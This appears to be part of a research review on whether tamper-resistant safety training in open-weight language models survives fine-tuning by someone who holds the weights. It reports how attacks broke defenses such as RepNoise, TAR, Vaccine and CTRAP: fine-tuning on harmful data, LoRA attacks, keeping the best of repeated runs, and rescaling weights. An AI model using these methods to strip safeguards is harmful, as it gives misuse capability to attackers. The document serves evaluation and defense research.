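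Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of three 1,000-step attacks on TAR failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score from about 25 percent to about 45 percent. When other researchers repeated each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60 percent.

That figure is the highest of five runs, some of which failed. The highest is the right figure for an attacker who has the weights and can repeat an attack in private, test each result and keep the best, but not for someone who fine-tunes a model once for an innocent purpose. The original average of 35.2 percent over 26 attacks was also a poor measure of security, because such an average can stay low while several attacks succeed.

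Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR held in some runs. The gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the researchers suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights ruined the model before the attack could make progress. When they chose settings that avoided these jumps, the loss fell smoothly and the attack succeeded consistently. This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, because the attack could still reach a harmful model. Tamirisa and colleagues had encountered a similar problem while developing TAR and chose their entropy loss to remove it, apparently with only partial success.

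Some safeguards also fail without any further training. An early public version of the TAR model failed when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the test questions.

TAR also degraded the model so much that a developer who wanted a useful one could hardly have released it. The later public version scored 5 percent on a test of school mathematics, down from 74 percent for the original model, and 21 percent on a programming test, down from 55. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". On one set of general harmful requests, it complied 19 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the original, perhaps because the new training had weakened the original model's tendency to refuse.

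Two causes of failure in adversarial-example defenses had reappeared in defenses of model weights within a year. RepNoise and TAR had both looked strong because of weak evaluation, and TAR also had something like masked gradients. The tests do not show that either defense was worthless. Qi and colleagues say that such methods may still raise an attacker's costs in some cases, and the failed runs support this.

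### Four templates

Designers of later defenses could learn from the problems with RepNoise and TAR. Zloczower and colleagues asked whether these newer defenses share a deeper weakness. They wrote the training objectives of their fifteen defenses in a common notation and found four templates. All four include an alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the released model refuses harmful requests and still does well on harmless ones. As before, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the harmful loss and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the capability loss.

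| Template | What the defender minimizes | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
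| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the model after a simulated attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Coupling trap | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

The robust basin has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' formula for images, except that the change $\delta$ applies to the weights or activations instead of the input. Training aims to keep the model safe under every change in a set $\Delta$, but the formula does not constrain the model outside that set. This is acceptable for images because the threat model forbids larger changes, but someone who holds the weights can keep training until they leave the set.

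Information removal adds a penalty, $R_{\text{purge}}$, such as RepNoise's noise term, on any useful structure in the activations for harmful text. The penalty acts on the activations that exist when the defender trains the model, but an attacker's training can produce new ones.

In a look-ahead defense, the defender simulates an attack and uses the penalty $R$ to shape the resulting model. TAR is meant to keep the model safe after the attack, while CTRAP, a self-destruction defense, is meant to make it useless. CTRAP simulates a single harmful step and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. The simulated attack is always short because the defender must run it repeatedly.

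A coupling trap is meant to make harmful training damage the model's general abilities, and it involves no simulation. SEAM arranges the gradients so that a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the capability loss. SDD trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent text on an unrelated subject, so an attacker who trains it to give real answers should damage its general ability to follow instructions. Both depend on a connection that the defender trained into the weights, which an attacker is free to train out.

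Zloczower and colleagues conclude that every template rests on a limited picture of the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. They are right that none of the four formulas guarantees protection against long attacks, but such attacks can still fail. TAR trains against 64-step attacks but withstood some of 500 steps or more. Protection can therefore extend beyond what the formula covers, though how far has to be measured.

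### Seventy-two runs

Zloczower and colleagues tried an attacker's simplest escalation, training for longer. They tested three robust-basin defenses (Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning), two look-ahead defenses (Booster and CTRAP) and one coupling trap (SDD). They applied each defense to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

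They measured each model at 21 points along the way. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request, and capability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. The defenses therefore added little to the amount of training needed to restore harmful behavior.

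Some attacks also made the model more capable. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception. VAA applies small changes to the weights during safety training and emphasizes the examples on which the model is currently weakest. Zephyr's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate, but VAA did not hold this well on the other three models. The defense also lowered Zephyr's capability score by more than a third before any attack, from 0.664 to 0.425. After the attack at the highest learning rate, the score was 0.378.

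The figure of 72 out of 72 includes any rise in harmfulness, however small, even if the model was no longer useful. For example, with VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, but capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker who wants a harmful and capable model has not obviously succeeded in that case. The runs are also far from independent, because they involve only six defenses and four models. The average rise and the comparison with undefended models are better evidence than the count.

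Zloczower and colleagues list several limits of their study. They ran each combination with only one random seed, and they treat the three learning rates as different attacks rather than repetitions. They used one data set and one training objective, and varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. Their capability test is small, and they had already used it to choose the settings for four of the six defenses. They did not test RepNoise, TAR, or any of the information-removal defenses. Because they stopped at 3,375 steps, they cannot say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. Their early measurements do not show the minimum training an attacker would need, because the learning rate was still warming up on a schedule set for the full-length run.

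Most of these limits make the results less precise without favoring either side. But the use of an ordinary attack, which took no account of how each defense works, makes the results more damaging to the defenses, because an adaptive attack would presumably have done at least as well.

### A standard test suite

Hossain and colleagues did search for stronger attacks. They used TamperBench to attack 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which imitate accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that met their capability condition. Each of the 21 models had a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 after at least one attack.

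Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defense built in. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. Even before any attack, though, TAR had cut the model's score on a demanding knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18. TamperBench's capability condition favors the attacker here because it measures losses from the defended model's starting point. An attack on TAR can therefore count as a success even if the attacker ends up with a model much weaker than the original Llama.

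They also rebuilt seven defenses from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. Four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both safety-trained models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the knowledge score on the Llama models to below 0.10, but average harmfulness was still 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

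The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with harmful examples making up 2 percent of the data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every tuned defense still ended at 0.82 or higher. The weak attack resembles what happens when a customer slips a few bad examples past a company's fine-tuning service, or a developer includes some by accident. Several of the defenses were designed with such cases in mind and may well be worth having there, but someone who holds the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

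### How far the closest record reaches

Qi and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues together tested fifteen different defenses. This list differs from the fifteen in Zloczower and colleagues' survey. None of the defenses they tested reliably kept models both safe under a long attack and about as capable as before. VAA on Zephyr came closest to staying safe, but it failed on capability.

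Counting fifteen failures would exaggerate the evidence, though. Circuit Breakers, one of the five built-in defenses in TamperBench, is best known as a protection against jailbreaks, and Booster, T-Vaccine and RSN-Tune were meant for weaker attackers than someone who holds the weights. Outsiders have tested considerably fewer defenses whose inventors claimed they would withstand a determined attacker with the weights. Nearly all the tests used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The studies cover safeguards that suppress or remove what a model has already learned, but not models that never learned it.

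The record on changed weights is also not fully independent of the older record on inputs. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who led the 2025 attacks on language-model defenses, also coauthored Qi and colleagues' paper, so some of the agreement between the two records comes from the same researchers.

Casper and colleagues reviewed a wider set of outside tests and found that adversarial fine-tuning undoes ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Methods designed to resist tampering have withstood several hundred steps at best when tested by people other than their inventors. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the TAR paper, and Frank Rudzicz, a coauthor of the RepNoise paper, both coauthored the review. Their involvement makes the estimate more credible, because inventors rarely have a motive to understate how well their own methods work.

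Casper and colleagues contrast it with claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually covers many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, describe the claims as resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. This makes the safeguards' inventors look more overconfident than the original comparison does.

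Several hundred steps is also a small obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether collecting suitable training data is a more serious barrier. If it isn't, a defense would have to be many times more resistant than today's to make much difference to a motivated attacker.

### Models already in circulation

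Casper and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Removing safeguards takes little effort; in one of TamperBench's experiments with larger models, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93.

These cases are weak evidence about tamper resistance, because the models generally had only ordinary refusal training, which was not designed to survive fine-tuning. They do show that many people want models without safeguards and can make them, so a tamper-resistant model would face real attackers soon after release.

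When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible before its release. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could collect specialist data but could not build such a model from scratch.

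Further training that rewarded compliance first brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test. It was then trained to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and expert data, and separately in cybersecurity.

OpenAI wanted to know how much harm the resulting models could do. Its internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below High, and the fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3 on one internal biology test and worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the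 company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

They also acknowledge that they did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates what those models could do in the worst case. As a result, gpt-oss probably added less to existing risks than the comparison suggests.

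The test is a sensible response to the record of broken safeguards because its result does not depend on any safeguard holding, but it provides almost no information about how to make one hold. OpenAI could release gpt-oss on this basis only because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous without its refusals. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and an open-weight model with the same abilities would have failed the test even without malicious training.

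## What search space, compute and gradients add to the attacker's chances

Many people expect safeguards in weights to fail even more often than input defenses did, because someone who holds the weights can do more than someone who only chooses inputs. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the weight holder "strictly" more powerful, since this attacker can both write any input and change the model. Whether the extra power matters for the comparison depends on what the attackers who broke input defenses could already do.

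### The containment argument

Take one model with weights $\theta$ and one safeguard, and fix what counts as a break. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{in}}$ be the set of white-box attacks that change only the input. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{w}}$ be the set open to a weight holder, who chooses both new weights $\theta'$ and an input $x$. A weight holder who sets $\theta' = \theta$ has left the model alone and can run any input attack on it, so the larger set contains the smaller. If $p(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ causes a break, then

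$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{in}} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{w}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{in}}} p(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{w}}} p(a).$$

Adding attacks to a set can't make its best attack worse. Athalye and colleagues reason in the same way about black-box attackers, who can't see inside the model, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But people don't always find the best attack, as the defenses with masked gradients showed.

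An attacker who has the weights of a refusal-trained model can do at least as well as one limited to prompts. Nasr and colleagues got past Circuit Breakers in every attempt using prompts alone, and anyone who downloads that model can use the same prompts without changing the weights. But a model that withstands prompts can still lose its refusals after a little fine-tuning, as Mazeika said of Llama-2.

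### Where the conditions fail

The inequality holds only if the model, the safeguard, the definition of a break and the attacker's resources stay the same. Most of these differ between adversarial-example defenses and tamper-resistant weights.

Forecasting the fate of tamper-resistant weights from the image record takes two steps. The first goes from input attacks on image classifiers to input attacks on language-model safeguards, and the second goes from there to attacks by someone who holds the weights. Containment covers only the second step. If nine in ten image defenses fail, that doesn't set a minimum failure rate of nine in ten for tamper-resistant language models, because nobody has shown that nine in ten of those would fail against input attacks.

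For some safeguards, the minimum is also too low to be informative. If a model never learned the dangerous material, a prompt attacker's chance of extracting it may be close to zero. The inequality then puts almost no limit on the weight holder's chance.

The definition of a break causes more trouble. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker allowed to fine-tune an image classifier could win trivially by training it to be inaccurate. That would not count as a break, because the point is to fool a classifier that someone else relies on. A forger who wants a bank's machine to misread a check, for example, gains nothing by ruining their own copy of its software.

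Prompt injection has the same structure. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the three trained-in defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, are meant to stop outsiders, who can't retrain the user's model. The third, Circuit Breakers, is aimed at jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and wants the model's own answer. Containment therefore applies cleanly to jailbreaks, but only if one harmful answer counts as a break for both attackers. If the weight holder must produce an altered model that is harmful and still capable, a successful prompt isn't enough.

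Resources matter least. An attacker who holds the weights has to run the model, and for a very large model that costs more than buying a few answers from a company. But most of the tampering record involves models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, for which this cost is a minor obstacle.

### Gradients

A customer of a closed service sees only the model's outputs, or at most the probabilities behind them. Someone who downloads the weights can also compute gradients, but so could the attackers in the image record. In their white-box attacks, Athalye and colleagues had full access to the defense except for the outcomes of any random choices it made while running. Gradient access is therefore no reason to expect more failures than the image record shows, because that record already reflects it.

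In attacks on a language model's prompt, the gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next, because prompts are made of separate words and an attacker can't move one word a hundredth of the way toward another. GCG, a gradient attack on prompts, runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Their gradient attack still succeeded 96 percent of the time against RPO, a defense that adds a protective prompt, but an attack using reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a score, reached 98 percent.

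Weights, like pixels, are numbers that an attacker can change by any amount. An attacker who has the weights also has a more exact target, a loss that measures how well the model fits a complete harmful answer. Prompt attackers often settle for a stand-in, such as making the model begin with an agreeable phrase. In this respect, fine-tuning a language model resembles the old attacks on images more closely than jailbreaking does.

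### Compute

Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how long the search took to converge. Nasr and colleagues recall that "simple and computationally inexpensive algorithms" broke image defenses far more effectively than any human could. Attackers seldom ran out of computing power, so having more would have changed few of the results. The weight holder's large compute budget is therefore a poor reason to expect tamper-resistant weights to fail more often than adversarial-example defenses did.

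Unlimited computing power would affect the two attackers differently. For some pictures, no permitted change fools the classifier, so no amount of searching will find one. But weights that are both harmful and capable certainly exist, such as those of the same model trained without the safeguard, and no norm bound prevents the weight holder from reaching them. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper resistance can only make the work onerous.

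The useful question about a safeguard in weights is therefore how many resources an attacker needs to remove it. The record of broken image defenses is little help in answering it, because those attackers rarely needed many.

### Thousands of numbers and billions

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A model with 8 billion weights gives the attacker about 2.6 million times as many numbers to change. Rando and colleagues give a lower general figure, often a thousandfold. The ratio doesn't by itself measure how much more the defender has to guard or the attacker has to search.

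A single gradient gives the attacker a direction for changing all the weights at once, so they don't have to try them one at a time. Their chances depend on how plentiful the combinations of weights they want are. Similarly, someone who walks through a dark room along a randomly chosen straight line will certainly reach a wall, because it extends in nearly every direction, but will almost certainly miss a string stretched across the room.

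Researchers measure something similar with the intrinsic dimension of a task. They freeze the original weights $\theta_0$ and train only a short list of numbers $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z, \qquad z \in \mathbb{R}^d, \quad d \ll D .$$

Here $D$ is the number of weights in the model, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads the $d$ trainable numbers across all $D$ weights. The intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$, is the smallest $d$ with which training reaches 90 percent of the score from training every weight. If full fine-tuning gets 85 percent of answers right, the target is 76.5 percent.

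Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured $d_{90}$ for language models with up to hundreds of millions of weights. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar task with questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. The true values are probably lower, since random projection is a crude method. A model trained from scratch for the study needed fewer and fewer numbers as its general training went on. Larger models also tended to need fewer, which suggests that they are easier to fine-tune.

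In a related shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, practitioners freeze each large table of weights $W$ and train a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, thin table and a short, wide one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 update, the smallest possible, has 8,192. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rank-32 updates covering less than half a percent of a model's weights, trained on only 100 problems, matched the math accuracy of full reinforcement learning.

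*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reduced the trainable update to rank 1, or 0.09 percent of the model, on spatial reasoning problems. The model solved all 128 problems in one test and between 196 and 199 of 200 in another. In a separate run with a larger update but only final answers in the training data, without worked solutions, the averages fell to about 30 of 128 and 24 of 200. Good training data mattered far more than the number of trainable weights, which suggests that a lack of suitable examples would hinder an attacker more than a limit on how many weights they can change.

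These tasks were all harmless, and in many of them training may mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning succeeded with as few as 13 trainable numbers, but only on models that had already learned to follow instructions. In its own experiments on base models, which haven't had that training, reinforcement learning with a small set of weights worked when the researchers chose the weights carefully but failed when they chose them at random.

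Removing a refusal should be one of the easy cases, because the model already has the knowledge. The knowledge probably also survived in models protected by RepNoise and TAR. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of a RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. A TAR model recovered much of its biosecurity score after training only on material that TAR was meant to let it keep. Neither set of examples should have taught the model what the safeguard was supposed to have removed. When a model has to learn something new, a low intrinsic dimension on sentence-matching tasks is much weaker evidence that the attack will be easy.

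Low-rank attacks have also done well against tamper-resistant models. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA in all 72 of their runs, so their attacker never needed the full space of weights. In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tried two attacks that differed only in that one updated every weight and the other used LoRA. The LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard despite searching a much smaller space, while the attack on every weight recovered only part of the lost score.

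The large search space makes tamper-resistant models harder to test. Rando and colleagues point out that testers of an image defense need to check that the gradient is usable in the space of inputs, while testers of a tamper-resistant model must check this in a much larger space and choose many more training settings. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's biosecurity tests, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Such thin coverage is a good reason to distrust a favorable result, but it doesn't show that the safeguard is weaker than an image defense.

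### Trying again in private

A safeguard that usually holds can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 99 percent chance in twenty. If the chance per attempt is 1 percent, twenty attempts give only an 18 percent chance, but 300 give 95 percent. The attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt. At an assumed $30 per attempt, the average cost of success is $150 at 20 percent and $3,000 at 1 percent. At these prices, a safeguard that defeats 99 percent of attempts would stop only attackers with very little money.

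The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose an attack works 40 percent of the time against half of all safeguards and never works against the other half. One attempt on a safeguard chosen at random still has a 20 percent chance of success. But five attempts have a 46 percent chance instead of the 67 percent that independence would give, and twenty have a 50 percent chance instead of 99, because repetition doesn't help against a safeguard that the attack can't break. Qi and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that luck explains a good deal of the variation for RepNoise and TAR. If a safeguard holds for a reason other than luck, the attacker needs a different attack.

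Attackers of image models could also work in private on their own copies and repeat a failed search from a new starting point. Like gradient access, private repetition is therefore mainly an advantage that weight holders have over customers of a closed service. The company running such a service can watch for misuse and enforce its rules, so each failed attempt risks discovery. Casper and colleagues count the loss of this central monitoring among the main difficulties of open release.

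The gain from one success differs much more. An altered photograph usually fools the classifier only about that photograph, so the attacker has to start again with the next. A jailbreak prompt may work for one request and fail for another. Successful fine-tuning produces a model that complies with harmful requests in general, without any further attack. The attacker can also give copies to people who couldn't have altered the model themselves.

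This means that one break can be enough for everyone, so the developer has to worry about the best attacker in the world rather than the typical one. It doesn't make the first break more likely.

### Keeping the model useful

The weight holder also has to meet the capability condition, a burden that the input attacker doesn't have. If $H$ means that the model has become harmful and $C$ that it is still capable, then

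$$\Pr[H \text{ and } C] = \Pr[H]\,\Pr[C \mid H] \le \Pr[H] .$$

The attacker's need to keep the model capable is the best argument for expecting safeguards in weights to fail less often than input defenses did. How much it lowers the attacker's chances depends on the defense and on how much damage the attacker can accept. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked CTRAP on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and the capability score fell about 13 percent, from 0.574 to 0.501. That attack would count as a failure if the largest acceptable loss on this score were 10 percent, but as a success if it were 15 percent. Attacking VAA reduced capability by more than this on one model, but Vaccine on Llama-2 was more capable after the attack than before. Zloczower and colleagues trained only on harmful answers and did not try to preserve other abilities, so a more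 careful attacker would probably lose less.

Rando and colleagues doubt that the burden exists, arguing that attackers "need not maintain the model's general capabilities" if they can still get the harmful information. That is true for someone who wants the answer to a single question, though the answer still has to be correct. It's less true for someone who wants help through months of laboratory work, which takes reasoning, memory of earlier results and the ability to find mistakes.

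Even that attacker can still use the original download for tasks it doesn't refuse, such as translating papers and writing ordinary code, and needs the altered copy only for the rest. Damage to the copy's unrelated abilities therefore matters very little. To stop this attacker, a self-destruction defense has to ruin the abilities that the harmful task requires, so a test of general knowledge may overstate how well the defense works.

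The defender may have an easier task in another way. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that an image classifier has to recognize guacamole whenever it appears and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. In principle, a developer could make a model useless on an entire dangerous subject. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, which would force the developer to block more and more ordinary material. TAR's garbled answers about microbiology suggest how much legitimate use could be lost.

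## Why weight changes have no natural limit, and what can be proved without one

Attackers in the image record could change a picture only within a norm bound, $\varepsilon$. No similar bound restricts how far someone who holds a model's weights can change them. This greatly changes what a defender can prove, because the mathematical guarantees for image classifiers depend on the bound.

### Why pictures had a bound

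To score a classifier on an altered picture, a researcher needs to know the correct label. If no pixel changes by more than about 3 percent of its range, a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat, so the researcher can reuse the original label without looking. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that this limit was convenient because a program could score any number of altered pictures as long as they stayed close to labeled ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had helped set up the problem this way a few years earlier. He and his coauthors at the time meant it as a toy problem and hoped a solution would carry over to harder ones.

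By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this hope had failed. They also argued that the bound had little to do with security. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change under any of the standard norms. Real attackers also seldom need to hide what they have done. The researchers looked for a real product or service that an attacker could threaten only with undetectable changes, and found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind.

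Gilmer and colleagues then tested Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier, which nobody had broken within its norm bound. They changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit readable, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image often worked too. This took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

Goodfellow partly disagreed, saying that research on small changes can still teach us something basic about neural networks. That seems right, and it is compatible with the criticism. The bound described few real attackers, but it gave researchers an exact problem they could prove things about.

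Jailbreak prompts don't have a bound either. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how freely they can choose an input, from those who must make undetectable changes to those who can submit anything. Their paper predates jailbreaks, but jailbreaks would fall at or near the unrestricted end, since people who write them don't care if the prompt looks strange. In lacking a bound, attacks on tamper-resistant weights therefore differ much more from the attacks in the three classifier studies than from those in Nasr and colleagues' study of language models.

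### What a bound makes provable

Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common label among many noisy copies of a picture, shows what a bound is worth. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee that works with any classifier. Suppose that the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the most common label comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. They prove that the answer stays the same for every change $\delta$ whose length is less than

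$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then

$$R \approx 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

The length of $\delta$ here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could reach a length of 0.64 by changing 100 pixel values by about 6 percent of their range each.

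The proof works because moving the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the classifier must give most of the copies the same label as before. In the example, a change of length 0.32 can reduce the winning label's share from 90 percent to 74 percent at worst. Only a change of at least 0.64 can reduce it to 50 percent, where another label could win. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer.

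No later attack can overturn this result, but the protection is modest. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand labels, the best smoothed classifier was correct and provably stable at a distance of 0.5 for 49 percent of test pictures. At a distance of 3, the figure was 12 percent, and the classifier labeled only 44 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

Anyone who offers a smoothing guarantee must also first specify a distance function, under the general definition in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). That paper applies smoothing to attackers who falsify labels in the training data.

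Smoothing and adversarial training, the two approaches that did best in the image record, both protect against changes of limited size. Most other defenses failed even though the attacker had to stay within the limit. The failures are therefore easier to carry over to weights than the successes, which is a reason to expect tamper-resistant weights to do somewhat worse than image defenses did.

### Why distance between weights means little

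A developer could still choose a way to measure the distance between sets of weights and try to prove that no small change removes the safeguard. But the size of a change in weights need not match the size of the resulting change in behavior.

A model with two weights and output $w_1 w_2 x$ behaves identically at the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because the weights multiply to 1 in both cases, even though the settings are about 9 apart. Doubling the output requires weights that multiply to 2. The nearest such point to (1, 1) is about (1.41, 1.41), a distance of 0.59. From (10, 0.1), raising the small weight to 0.2 is enough, a distance of 0.10. A guarantee that no change shorter than 0.2 can double the output would therefore be true at (1, 1) and false at (10, 0.1), although no user could tell the two settings apart.

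The choice of setting also affects training. The last column of this table gives the output for $x = 1$ after one gradient descent step toward a target of 2, with squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Weights | Output at the start | Shortest move that doubles it | Output after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.59 | 1.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 0.01 | 101 |

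Training from (1, 1) needs more than 70 steps to bring the output above 1.9. Training from (10, 0.1) gets very close to the target in one step, while training from (100, 0.01) overshoots and then moves further away with every step. These differences depend partly on the fixed learning rate. An attacker who raised it to about 0.41 could also get from (1, 1) to the target in one step. But a large network has many such pairs of weights, and one learning rate may not suit them all.

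Language models allow the same rescaling. Their attention layers, which determine how much each word influences the others, multiply the results of two tables of weights. Anyone who holds the weights can multiply one table by 10 and divide the other by 10 without changing what the model writes. So an attacker can choose a convenient starting point before training begins, and a bound measured from the released weights would not restrict that choice.

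### Zero information, one step

Since distance depends on an arbitrary scaling, a developer might prefer to certify a safeguard with a quantity that rescaling doesn't change, such as how much information the model has about the dangerous subject. RepNoise relied on this idea when it tried to turn the activations for harmful text into noise. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that information alone can't provide such a guarantee. Domenic Rosati was also the lead author of the RepNoise paper.

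They first define recovery time. Fix an attack $\mathcal{A}$, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the weights it trains. With $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, and $h$ again for the level of harmful loss that the attacker wants to reach, the recovery time is

$$\tau(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)] \le h\}.$$

A certificate takes some quantity $\gamma(\theta)$, which the developer can calculate at release, and turns it into a number of steps $b(\gamma(\theta))$ that the attack will certainly need. Now let $T_g$ stand for any rescaling that leaves both the model's outputs and $\gamma$ unchanged. The certificate gives every rescaled version the same number, so that number has to be true of the version that recovers fastest:

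$$b(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \inf_{g}\, \tau(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A}).$$

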